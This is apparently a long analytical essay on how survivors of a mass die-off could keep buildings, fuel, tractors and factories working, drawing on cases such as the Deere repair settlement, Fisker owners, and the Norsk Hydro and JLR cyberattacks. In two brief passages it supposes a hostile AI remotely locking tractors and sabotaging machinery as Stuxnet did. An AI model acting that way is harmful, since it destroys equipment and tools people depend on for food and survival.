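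Rain, broken water mains and storm surges could speed this up. When 2.1 inches of rain fell in an hour in July 2025, crews pumped out more than 15 million gallons, ENR reported. The city uses about a billion gallons of water a day, so a few large broken mains could bring in far more than the groundwater does. In 2012, seawater from Superstorm Sandy flooded nine tunnels under the rivers. The authority restored 80% of its service within five days, but salt kept damaging the equipment for years.

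Weisman also expects the steel columns under Lexington Avenue to buckle within 20 years. That seems too soon for uniform rusting in fresh water. At 0.1 mm a year on each side, a plate 15 mm thick would still have 11 mm left after 20 years. Weisman could be right in places where the water is salty or a column had already rusted badly. Few survivors would need a subway, but basements often hold generators, pumps and electrical switchgear, so it would make sense to empty them first.

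Land below sea level would be lost much sooner than the buildings on it. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and pumps keep it dry. Without pumping, if rainfall exceeded evaporation by 300 mm a year, the fields would be waterlogged in the first winter and under four metres of rainwater in about 13 years. Seepage would shorten that, and a broken dyke could flood the land within days. After Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans in 2005, engineers with pumps and fuel needed about six weeks to drain the city.

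### Fires that nobody puts out

People start most building fires, many of them while cooking, so an almost empty city would have fewer fires. The first weeks might be the most dangerous, when sick people leave stoves on and the fire brigade stops responding. Any fire could then spread until a river, a wide road or a change in the weather stopped it. In San Francisco in 1906, an earthquake broke the water mains, and fires burned for three days, destroying most of the 28,000 buildings the city lost.

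Weisman expects New York to burn within about two decades, after lightning ignites dead branches in Central Park and gas lines catch fire. The gas fires are doubtful, because leaks would have emptied most pipes years earlier. Pripyat has not burned down in 40 years, but it is mostly concrete, and firefighters work in the zone. In April 2020, wildfires destroyed abandoned villages there and came close to Pripyat, although hundreds of firefighters fought them. A suburb of wooden houses with dry brush growing between them would be at much greater risk.

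### How long buildings would stand

Rodriguez writes that infrastructure would only just be starting to decay after 100 years. This seems to conflict with her estimate, in the same draft, that skyscrapers would last less than a century and houses a few decades. The table compares her estimates with Weisman's and with what has happened so far.

| Structure | Rodriguez | Weisman | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
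| Wooden house | A few decades | Roof falls in after 50 years, 100 at most | Many unlivable within 5 years, with holes in ceilings after 10 |
| High-rise | Under a century | Some topple once their foundations are waterlogged; no date | Apartment blocks in Pripyat standing after 40 years |
| Other reinforced concrete | Several hundred years | Leaks rust the bars, which burst the concrete | Part of a school fell after 19 years |
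| Iron and steel | Up to thousands of years | 200–300 years for most large bridges | Depends on thickness and damp |

Mould and leaks appear within the first two years, so the statement about 100 years is wrong if it means that decay starts late. It makes sense only for massive structures, such as concrete dams and stone bridges, and only if "decay" means starting to fall down. Houses stand for about as long as estimated, but people could move in without repairs for only part of that time.

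Nobody has shown that skyscrapers would fall within a century. Sathorn Unique, a 49-storey concrete tower in Bangkok whose developer abandoned it unfinished in 1997, was still standing in 2025. But Bangkok has no frost, and neither this tower nor Pripyat shows how a tall steel frame would hold up with its foundations under water.

Rodriguez also argues that modern construction is more durable than ancient construction because it uses concrete, steel and iron. This probably isn't true of reinforced concrete, because carbonation can let the steel bars inside rust and split it. The concrete dome of the Pantheon in Rome, which has no steel bars, has lasted about 1,900 years.

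### Keeping a few roofs sound

Survivors could keep a few buildings dry with very little material, though they could not maintain a whole city. The most useful jobs are replacing missing tiles, clearing gutters, draining the pipes before the first frost, blocking holes against animals and pulling up saplings beside the walls. They should also open the windows regularly. Two people spending half a day a week on each of 20 buildings would add up to four full-time workers, which even a group of 1,000 could spare.

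Survivors should choose buildings on high ground, with steep roofs that shed water without drains. *伝統的木造建築物の耐久性*, a report on the durability of traditional wooden buildings, explains how Japanese builders protected timber in hot, wet summers. They used deep eaves to keep off the rain, stood posts on stones to separate them from damp soil, and let air move under the floor so that wet wood dried quickly. Earthquakes can also damage roofs. The Japan Times describes a house in the Fukushima zone where a tremor shook off roof tiles and wall panels, so someone would need to inspect the roofs after each earthquake.

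A building that can't be saved can still supply materials. Looters in Pripyat took the metal, and survivors probably would too. A block of flats with 3,000 cubic metres of concrete might contain 240 tonnes of steel bars. If rust had destroyed 30% of that, the remaining 168 tonnes would supply 1,000 people with 10 kilograms each per year for almost 17 years. Breaking the bars out by hand would be slow and dangerous, so survivors would do better to start with loose pipes, radiators and steel beams. Bricks are easy to reuse if the mortar is soft. Weisman expects stainless-steel pans to last for thousands of years.

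Rodriguez points out that survivors could melt this scrap instead of smelting ore. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Some finished parts are too valuable to melt, especially the long threaded screw that guides the cutting tool on a lathe. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to develop, but a survivor who found one in a dry workshop could use it to cut many more.

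## Vehicles, tractors and fuel

Some survivors could mend roofs and melt scrap only if the rest grew enough food for everyone. Rodriguez estimates that with the methods of the British agricultural revolution, one farm worker could support five other people. At that rate, about 170 people in a group of 1,000 would have to farm. With tractors, the number might fall to a few dozen.

If a medium-sized tractor works 50 hectares a year and each hectare yields a modest 2 tonnes of grain, the harvest would feed about 400 people at 250 kilograms each. A group of 1,000 would therefore need two or three tractors. Ploughing 50 hectares takes roughly 100 hours with a tractor, 2,500 days with a spade, or 125 days with a pair of horses trained to plough, which few survivors would have.

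Tractors would not be scarce. The United States has about 4 million, and if 1% of Americans survived, they would need about 8,400, or roughly one in every 480. Fuel, rubber and software would be harder problems.

### How long fuel and rubber keep

Ploughing, sowing and harvesting take about 60 litres of diesel per hectare, or 3,000 litres a year for each tractor. All 8,400 tractors together would use 0.15% of the US diesel stock a year, so spoilage matters more than the size of the stock, as with standby generators. The storage lives in the table are typical figures from suppliers and industry standards, which tend to be cautious.

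| Item | Typical storage life | What extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 3–6 months with ethanol in it, up to a year without | Stabiliser and a full, sealed, cool container: 1–3 years |
| Diesel | 6–12 months | Draining water, filtering, and killing microbes: several years |
| Lead-acid battery | About 6 months before it needs charging | Regular charging; new batteries stored without acid keep for years |
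| Tyres | About 10 years from manufacture for road use | Darkness, cool air, no weight on them |
| Nitrile rubber seals | 7–15 years | Sealed bags away from light and heat |

Petrol spoils because its lightest components evaporate, which makes engines hard to start, and because the rest reacts with oxygen to form a gum that blocks fuel systems. Diesel evaporates less, but water collects at the bottom of the tank, and microbes grow there and clog the filters.

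Old fuel often still works in a simple engine, especially if someone filters it and mixes it with fresher fuel. Diesel might stay usable for five years or more if survivors kept it in a large, cool tank and looked after it. Propane hardly deteriorates in a sealed tank and can run a converted petrol engine, but the supply would run out.

### Growing a tractor's fuel

Vegetable oil is the simplest substitute in an old diesel engine. It is thicker than diesel, so the driver usually starts the engine on diesel, heats the oil to about 70°C and then switches over. Modern high-pressure injectors tolerate it poorly.

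Ethanol suits petrol engines, but they need a richer mixture to burn it. Survivors would ferment grain or sugar crops and distil the result, which takes a lot of firewood. Rodriguez also suggests methanol, which she describes as fermented wood. People actually make methanol by heating wood without air and condensing the vapours, a process she describes elsewhere in her draft.

A tractor can also run on wood itself if it carries a gasifier, a steel reactor that turns wood into a gas the engine can burn:

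1. The driver fills a hopper with small, dry blocks of wood and lights the bottom.
2. Heat drives out the remaining water, then breaks the wood down into charcoal, vapour and tar.
3. A limited supply of air burns some of this material at more than 1,000°C, which destroys most of the tar.
4. The hot gases pass through glowing charcoal, which turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide (C + CO₂ → 2CO) and steam into carbon monoxide and hydrogen (C + H₂O → CO + H₂).
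5. The gas passes through a separator that removes ash, then a cooler and a filter. Any tar that gets through can jam the engine's valves.
6. The engine's own suction draws the gas in and mixes it with air.

About half of the gas from a gasifier is nitrogen, which doesn't burn, so a petrol engine typically loses 30 to 50% of its power. A diesel engine has no spark plugs, so it still needs some diesel or vegetable oil to ignite the gas, often 10 to 20% of its normal fuel use. The gas also contains carbon monoxide, which can kill people if a gasifier runs in a closed shed.

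Europeans ran vehicles on wood gas during the Second World War, when petrol was scarce. Commonly cited figures are about 500,000 vehicles in Germany by the end of the war, 73,000 in Sweden, 65,000 in France and 43,000 in Finland, including some 4,000 tractors. This is good evidence that ordinary mechanics can build and maintain gasifiers, although those mechanics had working steel mills and workshops.

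The table gives estimates of what running one tractor for a year would require with each fuel. The 3,000 litres of diesel contain about 108 gigajoules of energy. An engine that turns 30% of that into work delivers 9,000 kWh.

| Fuel | Assumptions | Amount needed | Land needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable oil | 1.5 tonnes of rapeseed per hectare, a third of it pressed out as oil | 3,200 litres | 6 hectares of crops |
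| Ethanol | 2 tonnes of wheat per hectare, 300 litres per tonne, 25% engine efficiency | 6,200 litres | 10 hectares of crops |
| Wood gas | 1.3 kg of dry wood per kWh, 3 tonnes of new wood per hectare per year | 12 tonnes | 4 hectares of woodland |

A private car that burns 1,200 litres of petrol a year would need about three hectares of wheat to run on biofuel instead. That wheat could feed 24 people, so Rodriguez fairly calls the land needed to keep one car running "immense". But biofuel is well worth growing for a tractor, which can work 50 hectares on the oil from 6. Wood gas leaves the fields free for food, but it requires cutting and drying 12 tonnes of small wood blocks.

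### Software locks on farm machinery

Survivors with good fuel might still be unable to repair a modern tractor. Its engine, transmission and other systems have electronic controllers that exchange messages over shared wires. When a sensor signals a fault, the controllers store a code and may reduce the engine's power. A mechanic then needs a computer with the right software to read the code, test the repair and restore full power.

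Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, used to give the full version of this software only to its dealers. According to the FTC, the US competition regulator, no other tools can do every electronic repair on Deere's equipment. Mechanics also need software to "pair" a new electronic part with the machine. This especially hinders scavenging, because a controller from an identical abandoned tractor may not work until somebody programs it.

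A manufacturer or dealer can also lock some machines remotely. In spring 2022, Russian troops stole farm equipment from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, reported that the thieves took machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found they could not use them. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) put the haul at 27 vehicles worth nearly $5 million. The trade publication Farm Equipment identified the dealer as Agrotek and wrote that GPS last placed the equipment in the village of Zakhan Yurt. These accounts all rely on one CNN report and its unnamed source, so their agreement does not make the details more certain.

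As with the Deye inverters, nobody could send a command to lock a tractor once the network was down, so a tractor still unlocked by then would probably stay unlocked. But a hostile AI could lock tractors before that, and those might be useful only for their engines, axles, hydraulics and tyres.

### What the right to repair would give survivors

American farmers gained much better access to Deere's software in 2026. In April, Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a class action by farmers (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). In July, it settled a lawsuit by the FTC and five states, which it had called baseless, without admitting wrongdoing. For ten years, Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. It promised to comply while the settlement awaited a judge's approval.

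The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) covers resetting electronic locks and replacing and reprogramming controllers. It excludes controllers from one unnamed engine supplier until that supplier approves. It also requires Deere to provide offline diagnostics and reprogramming by 31 December 2026.

Offline repair would be the most useful of these rights after a catastrophe, but someone would have to prepare for it beforehand. John Deere (2025) launched its repair tool for owners, starting at $195 per machine per year. John Deere's *Access all the tools you need* describes a one-year licence and offline access to diagnostic data the user has already downloaded for a machine. The dealer AgPro tells customers to prepare the software before they go offline.

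A survivor who found a farmer's laptop might therefore be able to repair that farmer's tractors but not the neighbour's. The tool also has to authenticate its user, and if it checks the licence date, it could stop working within a year. The settlement somewhat improves survivors' prospects, mainly because more farms will have the software, but it does not require Deere to make tools that work without the company.

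### How Fisker's owners kept their cars going

The American carmaker Fisker went bankrupt in June 2024 and left about 11,000 owners with an electric car, the Ocean, that depended heavily on its software. Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company* describes how owners formed an association that grew to 4,000 members. They hired technical experts, studied the messages between the car's controllers and published software tools.

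The owners had some successes. According to the Fisker Owners Association's *How we got here*, some cars developed a fault in November 2024 that made the central screen restart endlessly, and the only remedy was an expensive new module. By January 2025 the association had a software fix. It also organised a mobile repair service in Europe and a bulk purchase of key fobs, which had cost about $1,000 each. Two new companies, one in California and one in Europe, began supplying parts.

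They had less success with anything somebody else controlled. Fisker's bankruptcy cut off access to its diagnostic tool in summer 2024. According to the Fisker Owners Association's *FOA Wins*, the association obtained access for repair shops, but American Lease, which had bought Fisker's remaining cars, began charging for it and then blocked it. American Lease had also paid $2.5 million for Fisker's source code and cloud services. Its unsigned agreement to connect the owners' cars failed over costs, and the cars lost their cloud services in April 2025.

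Thousands of owners were still driving their Fisker Oceans every day in 2026, according to the Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026* (2026). Electrek's claim that the cars lost "critical functionality" when the servers went down therefore seems too strong as a general description. But some cars had stopped working for good, and windscreens were scarce.

The owners still relied on a large outside economy. The supplier of the door handles and phone-key controller kept supporting its parts and worked with the association on new key software. Magna, which built the car, and other suppliers had written much of the core software, so owners could not simply replace the safety systems. They also needed independent mechanics, parts sellers and the internet. A thousand survivors would have none of this help, but they could choose a simpler vehicle than the Ocean.

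### Why an old tractor is the better find

The table compares a popular tractor from the 1960s and 1970s with one of Deere's large current models, using approximate figures.

| | Massey Ferguson 135 (1964–75) | John Deere 8R |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 34 kW | 170–300 kW |
| Weight | 1.5 tonnes | More than 10 tonnes |
| Fuel injection | Mechanical | Electronic |
| Exhaust treatment | None | Filter and diesel exhaust fluid |
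| Repairs | Hand tools and a manual | Hand tools, plus software for many faults |

The newer tractor can do several times as much work per driver, which matters on a farm of thousands of hectares, but the old one is enough for 50 hectares. The old tractor's engine needs no electronics, and if the battery is flat, people can start it by rolling the tractor downhill.

The newer tractor also depends on diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water that cleans its exhaust and keeps for only a year or two. If the fluid runs out or goes bad, the software cuts the engine's power. Survivors would need to make more fluid or find a way to override the restriction.

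Massey Ferguson built roughly half a million of its model 135 tractors, and many farms still have a working tractor of that age. Even if only one American tractor in fifty has no electronic controls, there are 80,000 of them, more than nine times as many as the survivors in the 1% case would need.

### Could scavenged parts last for decades?

Rodriguez thinks survivors could keep vehicles running for "at least decades, and maybe indefinitely", using parts from abandoned vehicles and stockpiles. As a first check, the decay formula implies that the tractor surplus would last ln(480)/0.145, or about 43 years, if there are 480 tractors for each one needed and they decay at BEA's price-based rate of 14.5% a year.

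Engine wear is unlikely to shorten this period by much. A tractor that averages 25 kW would need to run for 360 hours a year to deliver its 9,000 kWh. Many tractor engines run for about 10,000 hours before a major overhaul, or 28 years at that rate. Pistons, gears and injection pumps from other tractors could keep for decades if survivors coated them in oil and stored them somewhere dry.

Rubber is a bigger problem because it ages even when unused. Spare tyres made in the same few years will all harden and crack at around the same time, so a large stock adds less time than the formula implies. Cool, dark storage slows this ageing, and a slow tractor can use a cracked tyre that would be dangerous on a fast car. Survivors could also fit steel wheels, which were standard on tractors until the 1930s. These damage paved roads but work well in fields. Seals are harder to do without, though people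 can cut flat gaskets from leather, cork or cardboard.

Cuba is a partial precedent. Cubans have kept American cars from the 1950s running for about 70 years, often with engines from other vehicles and parts they made themselves. But they did not rely on scavenging alone, because they could import fuel, tyres and Soviet machinery.

The claim that vehicles could last for decades therefore seems right for simple tractors, which can work slowly on bad tyres or steel wheels, but doubtful for modern cars and for tractors that need paired electronics. Keeping vehicles running indefinitely would require new rubber and precision parts. Rodriguez notes that natural rubber comes from only a few places in the tropics, so most survivors would have to trade for it.

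If a group of 1,000 people resembled the US population, it would probably include about three vehicle mechanics, enough to keep a few old tractors running with parts from other tractors. A town of 100,000 would need about 250 tractors and could support workshops that rebuild engines and press oil. A group of 10 million would need about 25,000 tractors and could machine many new parts. If it had oil wells and a refinery nearby, it might also be able to make diesel again.

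## Automated factories when their software fails

A group that wanted to machine its own tractor parts in a modern factory would need lathes, steel, electricity and several layers of software, some of it running on computers elsewhere. Cyberattacks give an idea of how much each layer matters, because they usually disable software and leave the machines undamaged. The aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept most of its production going after an attack in 2019, partly by hand, but the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped production completely for about five weeks after one in 2025.

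### From sensors to suppliers

The lowest layer of a factory is its machines, with their motors, valves and sensors. Each machine or group of machines has a programmable controller, a rugged computer that reads the sensors, runs its program and switches the motors and valves many times a second. Operators monitor the process and change settings on supervisory screens. Production-planning software tracks orders and stock and works out what each machine should make next. Outside the factory, suppliers deliver parts, and cloud services run programs in another company's data centre.

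| Layer | What stops without it | Possible bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and sensors | The machine itself | Repair, or parts from another machine |
| Programmable controllers | Every machine they control | Reload the program, use hand controls if there are any, or wire simple motors to switches |
| Supervisory screens | Central monitoring and changes of settings; machines may keep running | Gauges, control panels on the machines, people with radios |
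| Production-planning software | Work, once nobody knows what to make or where the parts are | Paper and whiteboards |
| Suppliers and cloud services | Production, once stocks run out or a program needs the missing service | Stockpiles, scavenging, a simpler product |

The upper layers of a factory's software would probably fail first after most people died, since they depend on networks, data centres and other companies. They are also the easiest to replace with paper, at least in a factory that makes simple things. Losing a controller is more serious, because a person can switch a fan on and off but cannot open a dozen valves in the right order within a second. Controllers often handle safety as well, such as stopping a press when somebody reaches into it, so bypassing one can be dangerous.

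Controllers can also lose their programs or settings while idle. Many older controllers and many computer-controlled machine tools store these in memory that needs a small battery when the power is off. The batteries typically last a few years, so a machine tool that has been without power for five years may not start, even if all its moving parts are sound. Survivors could avoid this by replacing the batteries early and copying the settings onto paper.

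A few cyberattacks have damaged machinery instead of only disabling office computers. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, altered the controllers of uranium centrifuges in Iran and probably destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges. A hostile AI might damage other machinery in the same way.

### Norsk Hydro on pen and paper

The ransomware attack on Norsk Hydro began on the night of 19 March 2019. It disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, and the company took its whole network offline to stop the damage from spreading. In the first days, all 35,000 employees had to work with pen and paper (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*).

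Hydro's power stations, mines and alumina refineries ran normally, as did its smelters and rolling mills, though these needed more manual work. The attack mainly disrupted Extruded Solutions, the business that pushes hot aluminium through shaped dies to make parts for some 30,000 customers. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that it was at half capacity two days after the attack. The table gives later figures from Hydro (2019), Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*, Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) and Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant*.

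| Date in 2019 | Extrusion and tubing units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 50% (whole business) | |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost nothing |
| 27 March | 70–80% (whole business) | 20% |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| Early April | 85% | About 60% |

Hydro's presses mostly still worked after the ransomware attack. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, production was not directly connected to the company's shared computer platform, so most factories could carry on for a while. But they lacked information. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and at its plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, software told workers which one to take off the shelf. Staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or private email. They printed the orders on old computers from a storeroom, and idle salespeople carried the sheets to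 the presses.

A few plants already had their information on paper. The sales manager at Lichtervelde in Belgium distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday. The attack came early on a Tuesday, and his factory ran almost as usual. In Hamburg, staff had printed a list of 16,000 spare parts months earlier, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*.

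Accounts differ on what Hydro's pensioners did. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some machinery was so automated that no current employee had ever run it by hand, and that retired workers came back to offer that skill. He thought headlines about pensioners saving Hydro went too far. Briggs writes that the retirees knew the old paper system, and BloombergQuint describes pensioners in Magnor, Norway, helping to print and sort orders. They may have done different jobs at different plants, but the evidence that they ran machines is thin. Molland's remark that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and learned that it should put some manual controls back is more useful to anyone designing a factory.

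The attack cost Hydro more than 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $71 million by Briggs' account. Survivors would avoid many of the problems that made it so expensive. For example, a town that wants a few hundred identical roof beams doesn't need software to choose among 50,000 dies. But Hydro still had electricity, raw materials and its entire workforce, and could get outside help. Its plant in Magnor lost the program that runs its production line and recovered because an employee at a similar plant in Denmark sent a copy on a flash drive. In Tønder, also in Denmark, the IT team bought a server and 25 PCs and wrote a new shop-floor system.

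### Why Jaguar Land Rover stopped completely

JLR shut down its own systems after hackers got into them in late August 2025. Production restarted on 8 October and returned to normal by mid-November, according to JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). JLR usually builds about 1,000 cars a day, so losing five weeks of five working days would mean about 25,000 fewer cars. A group of young English-speaking hackers claimed the attack, but investigators now suspect Russian hackers, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026).

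The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on JLR cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. That may be somewhat too high, because it assumes production would not fully recover until January 2026. JLR reported a one-off cost of £196 million, excluding lost sales, according to London Business School's *The new cybersecurity imperative*. Its quarterly result went from a profit of £398 million to a loss of £485 million, although JLR (2025) also blames American tariffs and the end of older Jaguar models.

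JLR could not keep individual plants running as Hydro could, because it had no way to isolate plants or functions, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack*. In *Here's Why the JLR Cyberattack Is Taking Forever to Fix*, Collins (2025) cites a security expert who said that a company of JLR's size typically has hundreds or thousands of systems that nobody designed to work together. Collins adds that carmakers can't easily practise for such a failure, because a drill that stops the assembly line would be very expensive.

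The product is also much harder to make from paper instructions, because successive cars on a line may have different engines, seats and colours, and each part has to reach the line at the right moment. Insurance Business' *We don't know where 40,000 new cars are* points out that real-time schedules and automatic calls for parts leave little slack. If each car takes 2,000 separately delivered components, a company making 1,000 cars a day has 2 million deliveries to track. A clerk who tracked one every 30 seconds would finish 960 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need about 2,100 clerks working without mistakes.

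Cars can be made without computers, though. Ford built nearly 2 million in 1923 without them, largely because it made one model with few options. JLR's factories needed their software because they built a variety of cars and kept small stocks.

It is also unclear how much of the stoppage was unavoidable. JLR shut systems down as a precaution, and Collins doubts that the company will ever reveal how much damage the hackers did. Survivors might be able to take more risks with a compromised network, especially if they isolated it. JLR's restart still gives some idea of the work involved. According to JLR (2025), it restarted engines, batteries, pressed metal, body and paint shops, and the centre that sends out parts before whole vehicles. JLR did this with about 34,000 employees, government support and suppliers waiting to deliver.

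Other carmakers depend on outside computers. Volkswagen's production platform, which links 43 factories, runs on Amazon's cloud, and Mercedes-Benz uses Microsoft's. When Amazon's service failed for 15 hours in October 2025, there were no widespread stoppages in car production. This is some evidence that factories can get through a short outage, but survivors would face a permanent one.

### How many people a factory without workers needs

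Some companies say their factories can run with nobody in them. Fanuc, a Japanese company that makes robots and controllers, has had robots building other robots since about 2001 and has said its lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. The Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 with a capacity of 10 million phones a year. Xiaomi says the plant can run around the clock in the dark.

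These claims cover only production workers, not the technicians who repair the robots, the people who bring materials, or the engineers who prepare the line for a new model. As of 2026, neither company appears to have published a full count of such staff, so outsiders can't say with confidence how many people the plants need. In 2012, a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands had 128 robot arms and still needed several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a comparable plant in China.

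In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could do without people but describe today's factories in similar terms. Cotra says that people in almost fully automated plants still pick things up and put them down. Lee says companies keep them because a simple robot can often do 90% of a task cheaply, and it makes more sense to have a person set a box of parts beside it than to buy a robot that can walk over and fetch the box.

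Small faults are the other reason. If a line has 100 machines in a row, with no stocks of half-finished parts between them, it runs only when all 100 work. With independent faults, the share of time it runs is

*A* = *a*^100

where *a* is the share of time that each machine works. If each works 99.9% of the time, the line runs 90% of the time. At 99%, it runs 37% of the time, and at 95% it hardly runs at all. Stocks between the machines soften this, but survivors would still need to keep an automated line in far better condition than a workshop where each machine can be used alone.

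A highly automated factory would probably stop within days or weeks of losing its staff. Even Fanuc claims no more than a month of unattended operation. Restarting the factory would take fewer people than restarting an ordinary one, but they would have to understand robots, controllers and that particular production line.

### What automation does to skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such people might be hard to find. Engineers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks nobody worked out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that this leaves people with the hardest work and takes away the practice that would prepare them for it.

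Controlling equipment by hand is partly a matter of timing. Suppose a furnace takes ten minutes to respond to its burner. A novice who sees that it is too cold turns up the flame every minute, and has made ten corrections before the first one takes effect. The furnace then gets much too hot, and the novice turns the flame down too far in the same way. An experienced operator makes one adjustment and waits. But this skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner.

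Knowledge of the process fades too. People acquire it mainly by trying things and seeing the result, and classroom lessons without practice do not replace this. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant, but someone who takes over from a failed computer has no such time. Watching the screens isn't enough, because even a motivated person can't watch attentively for a rare event for much more than half an hour.

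In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that skill. Molland's account of Hydro 36 years later fits this well. If only five retired workers know how to run a machine manually, the chance that at least one survives is 41% if 10% of people survive, and 5% if 1% do. A pandemic that was deadliest for the old would lower these chances further.

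*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable without removing these problems. Experiments suggest that some skills fade more than others. In 2014, a NASA-led team tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they could still fly by hand fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A 2025 study at four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies done without AI. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22% after AI became a routine aid at the clinics, although other changes there might explain part of the drop.

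Survivors restarting a cold factory would have time to read the manuals and test one motor at a time, whereas the operators Bainbridge had in mind must take over a running process within minutes. Many plants were started manually anyway, even where normal running was automatic. The loss of diagnostic skill would still be a problem, because machines that have stood idle for years will have many faults, including some in the sensors people use to find the others.

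### A lathe, a cement works and a car plant

Whether automation stops survivors from using a factory depends mostly on what the factory makes. The table compares three cases, using typical figures for the first two and JLR's for the third.

| | Machine tool | Cement works | Car assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One part at a time | 3,000 tonnes a day | 1,000 cars a day |
| Staff | 1 machinist | About 130 | About 34,000, with some 120,000 more jobs at suppliers |
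| Energy | 5–10 kW | 12 MW, plus 400 tonnes of coal a day | Tens of megawatts |
| Inputs | Steel, cutting tools, oil | Limestone, clay, gypsum | Thousands of components from many firms |
| Software | None on a manual lathe | Controllers and screens | Every layer |
| Smallest likely group | 1,000 | 10 million | None for a modern car |

A lathe needs the least to keep working. An old one is controlled with gears, levers and handwheels, so a machinist can use it as long as there is power to turn it. A computer-controlled lathe has its own controller and usually works without a network, since the operator can type instructions at its panel. The United States has about 300,000 machinists, so a random group of 1,000 Americans would include 0.9 on average, and about 40% of such groups would have none. A patient beginner could learn basic turning from books, but would ruin some steel and face a real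 risk of injury.

A cement works makes a single product, so it hardly needs planning software, but its scale makes it hard to run. The kiln is a huge steel tube that turns slowly while a flame heats the limestone and clay inside to about 1,450°C. If a hot kiln stops turning, it can bend under its own weight, so operators need a backup motor and a power supply for it. The plant draws 12 MW, which is most of what a town of 100,000 would use at a tenth of today's American electricity use per person. A town that size would have only about four cement workers.

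The town would also have little use for the kiln's output. At today's American rate of roughly 300 kilograms per person a year, the kiln would make the town's annual supply in ten days, and a town surrounded by empty buildings would need far less. Rather than run a 3,000-tonne kiln slowly, people would do better to burn limestone with wood at about 900°C in a small stone kiln and make lime mortar for repairs. A group of 10 million would have several hundred cement workers and enough demand to keep one plant busy.

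Even a group of 10 million people could not assemble modern cars. If they were chosen at random from the British population, they would include about 5,000 of JLR's employees and 17,000 of its suppliers' workers, around a seventh of each workforce, and many essential parts would still come from abroad. Modern cars also need chips. The group could perhaps build a simple truck with few variants, as Ford did, but it would have no reason to try for decades because so many existing vehicles would remain. The United States, for example, has about 280 million vehicles, or more than 80 per survivor if 1% of Americans survive.

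### When to take the motors instead

Survivors should generally strip a factory for parts if they already have plenty of what it made, or if it needs more suppliers than they could replace. A car plant meets both conditions. Restarting a factory makes more sense if its products, such as batteries, wear out or deteriorate in storage and can be made by a simpler process. A town could melt down the lead from old car batteries and cast new plates without restarting an automated line.

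The best things to take are ordinary electric motors from fans, pumps and conveyors. A mechanic can unbolt one in an hour or two, and most run directly from a three-phase supply with a switch and an overload cut-out. A 5.5 kW motor does the work of about 70 people, since one person can sustain roughly 75 watts. Two such motors would use about as much power as the workshop in the budget for 1,000 people.

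Robot motors are much less convenient, because they need a matching electronic drive and a sensor that reports their position. Salvagers should take the whole control cabinet with the motor, though a software lock may still prevent the motor from working with other equipment. Manual lathes, drills and milling machines from the factory's own repair shop would be worth more to a small group than all the robots on the line, because they can make parts for other machines. They are heavy, however, and survivors would have to bolt them down and level them again.

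Stripping a factory also makes it harder for a larger group to restart it later. A group that needs only a few motors could take them from warehouses and office buildings first and leave the most useful factories whole. If it has to dismantle a factory, it should save the manuals, wiring diagrams and copies of the controllers' programs, and label the cables before cutting them.

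## Chip fabs without their engineers

A chip factory, or fab, is probably the hardest factory for survivors to restart, and they might be unable to make any chips even if the fab were undamaged. Like a car plant, it depends on many suppliers and on every layer of software, but it also makes features so small that a speck of dust can ruin them.

### From wafer to chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across in modern plants. It builds many copies of a chip on each wafer by repeating a cycle like this one:

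1. A deposition tool adds a thin film of metal or insulator, in some cases one layer of atoms at a time.
2. Another tool spreads a light-sensitive coating over the film, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it.
3. A developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching tool cuts the film underneath with electrically charged gas.
4. For some layers, an implanter fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.
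5. Cleaning tools remove residue, and measuring tools check the result.

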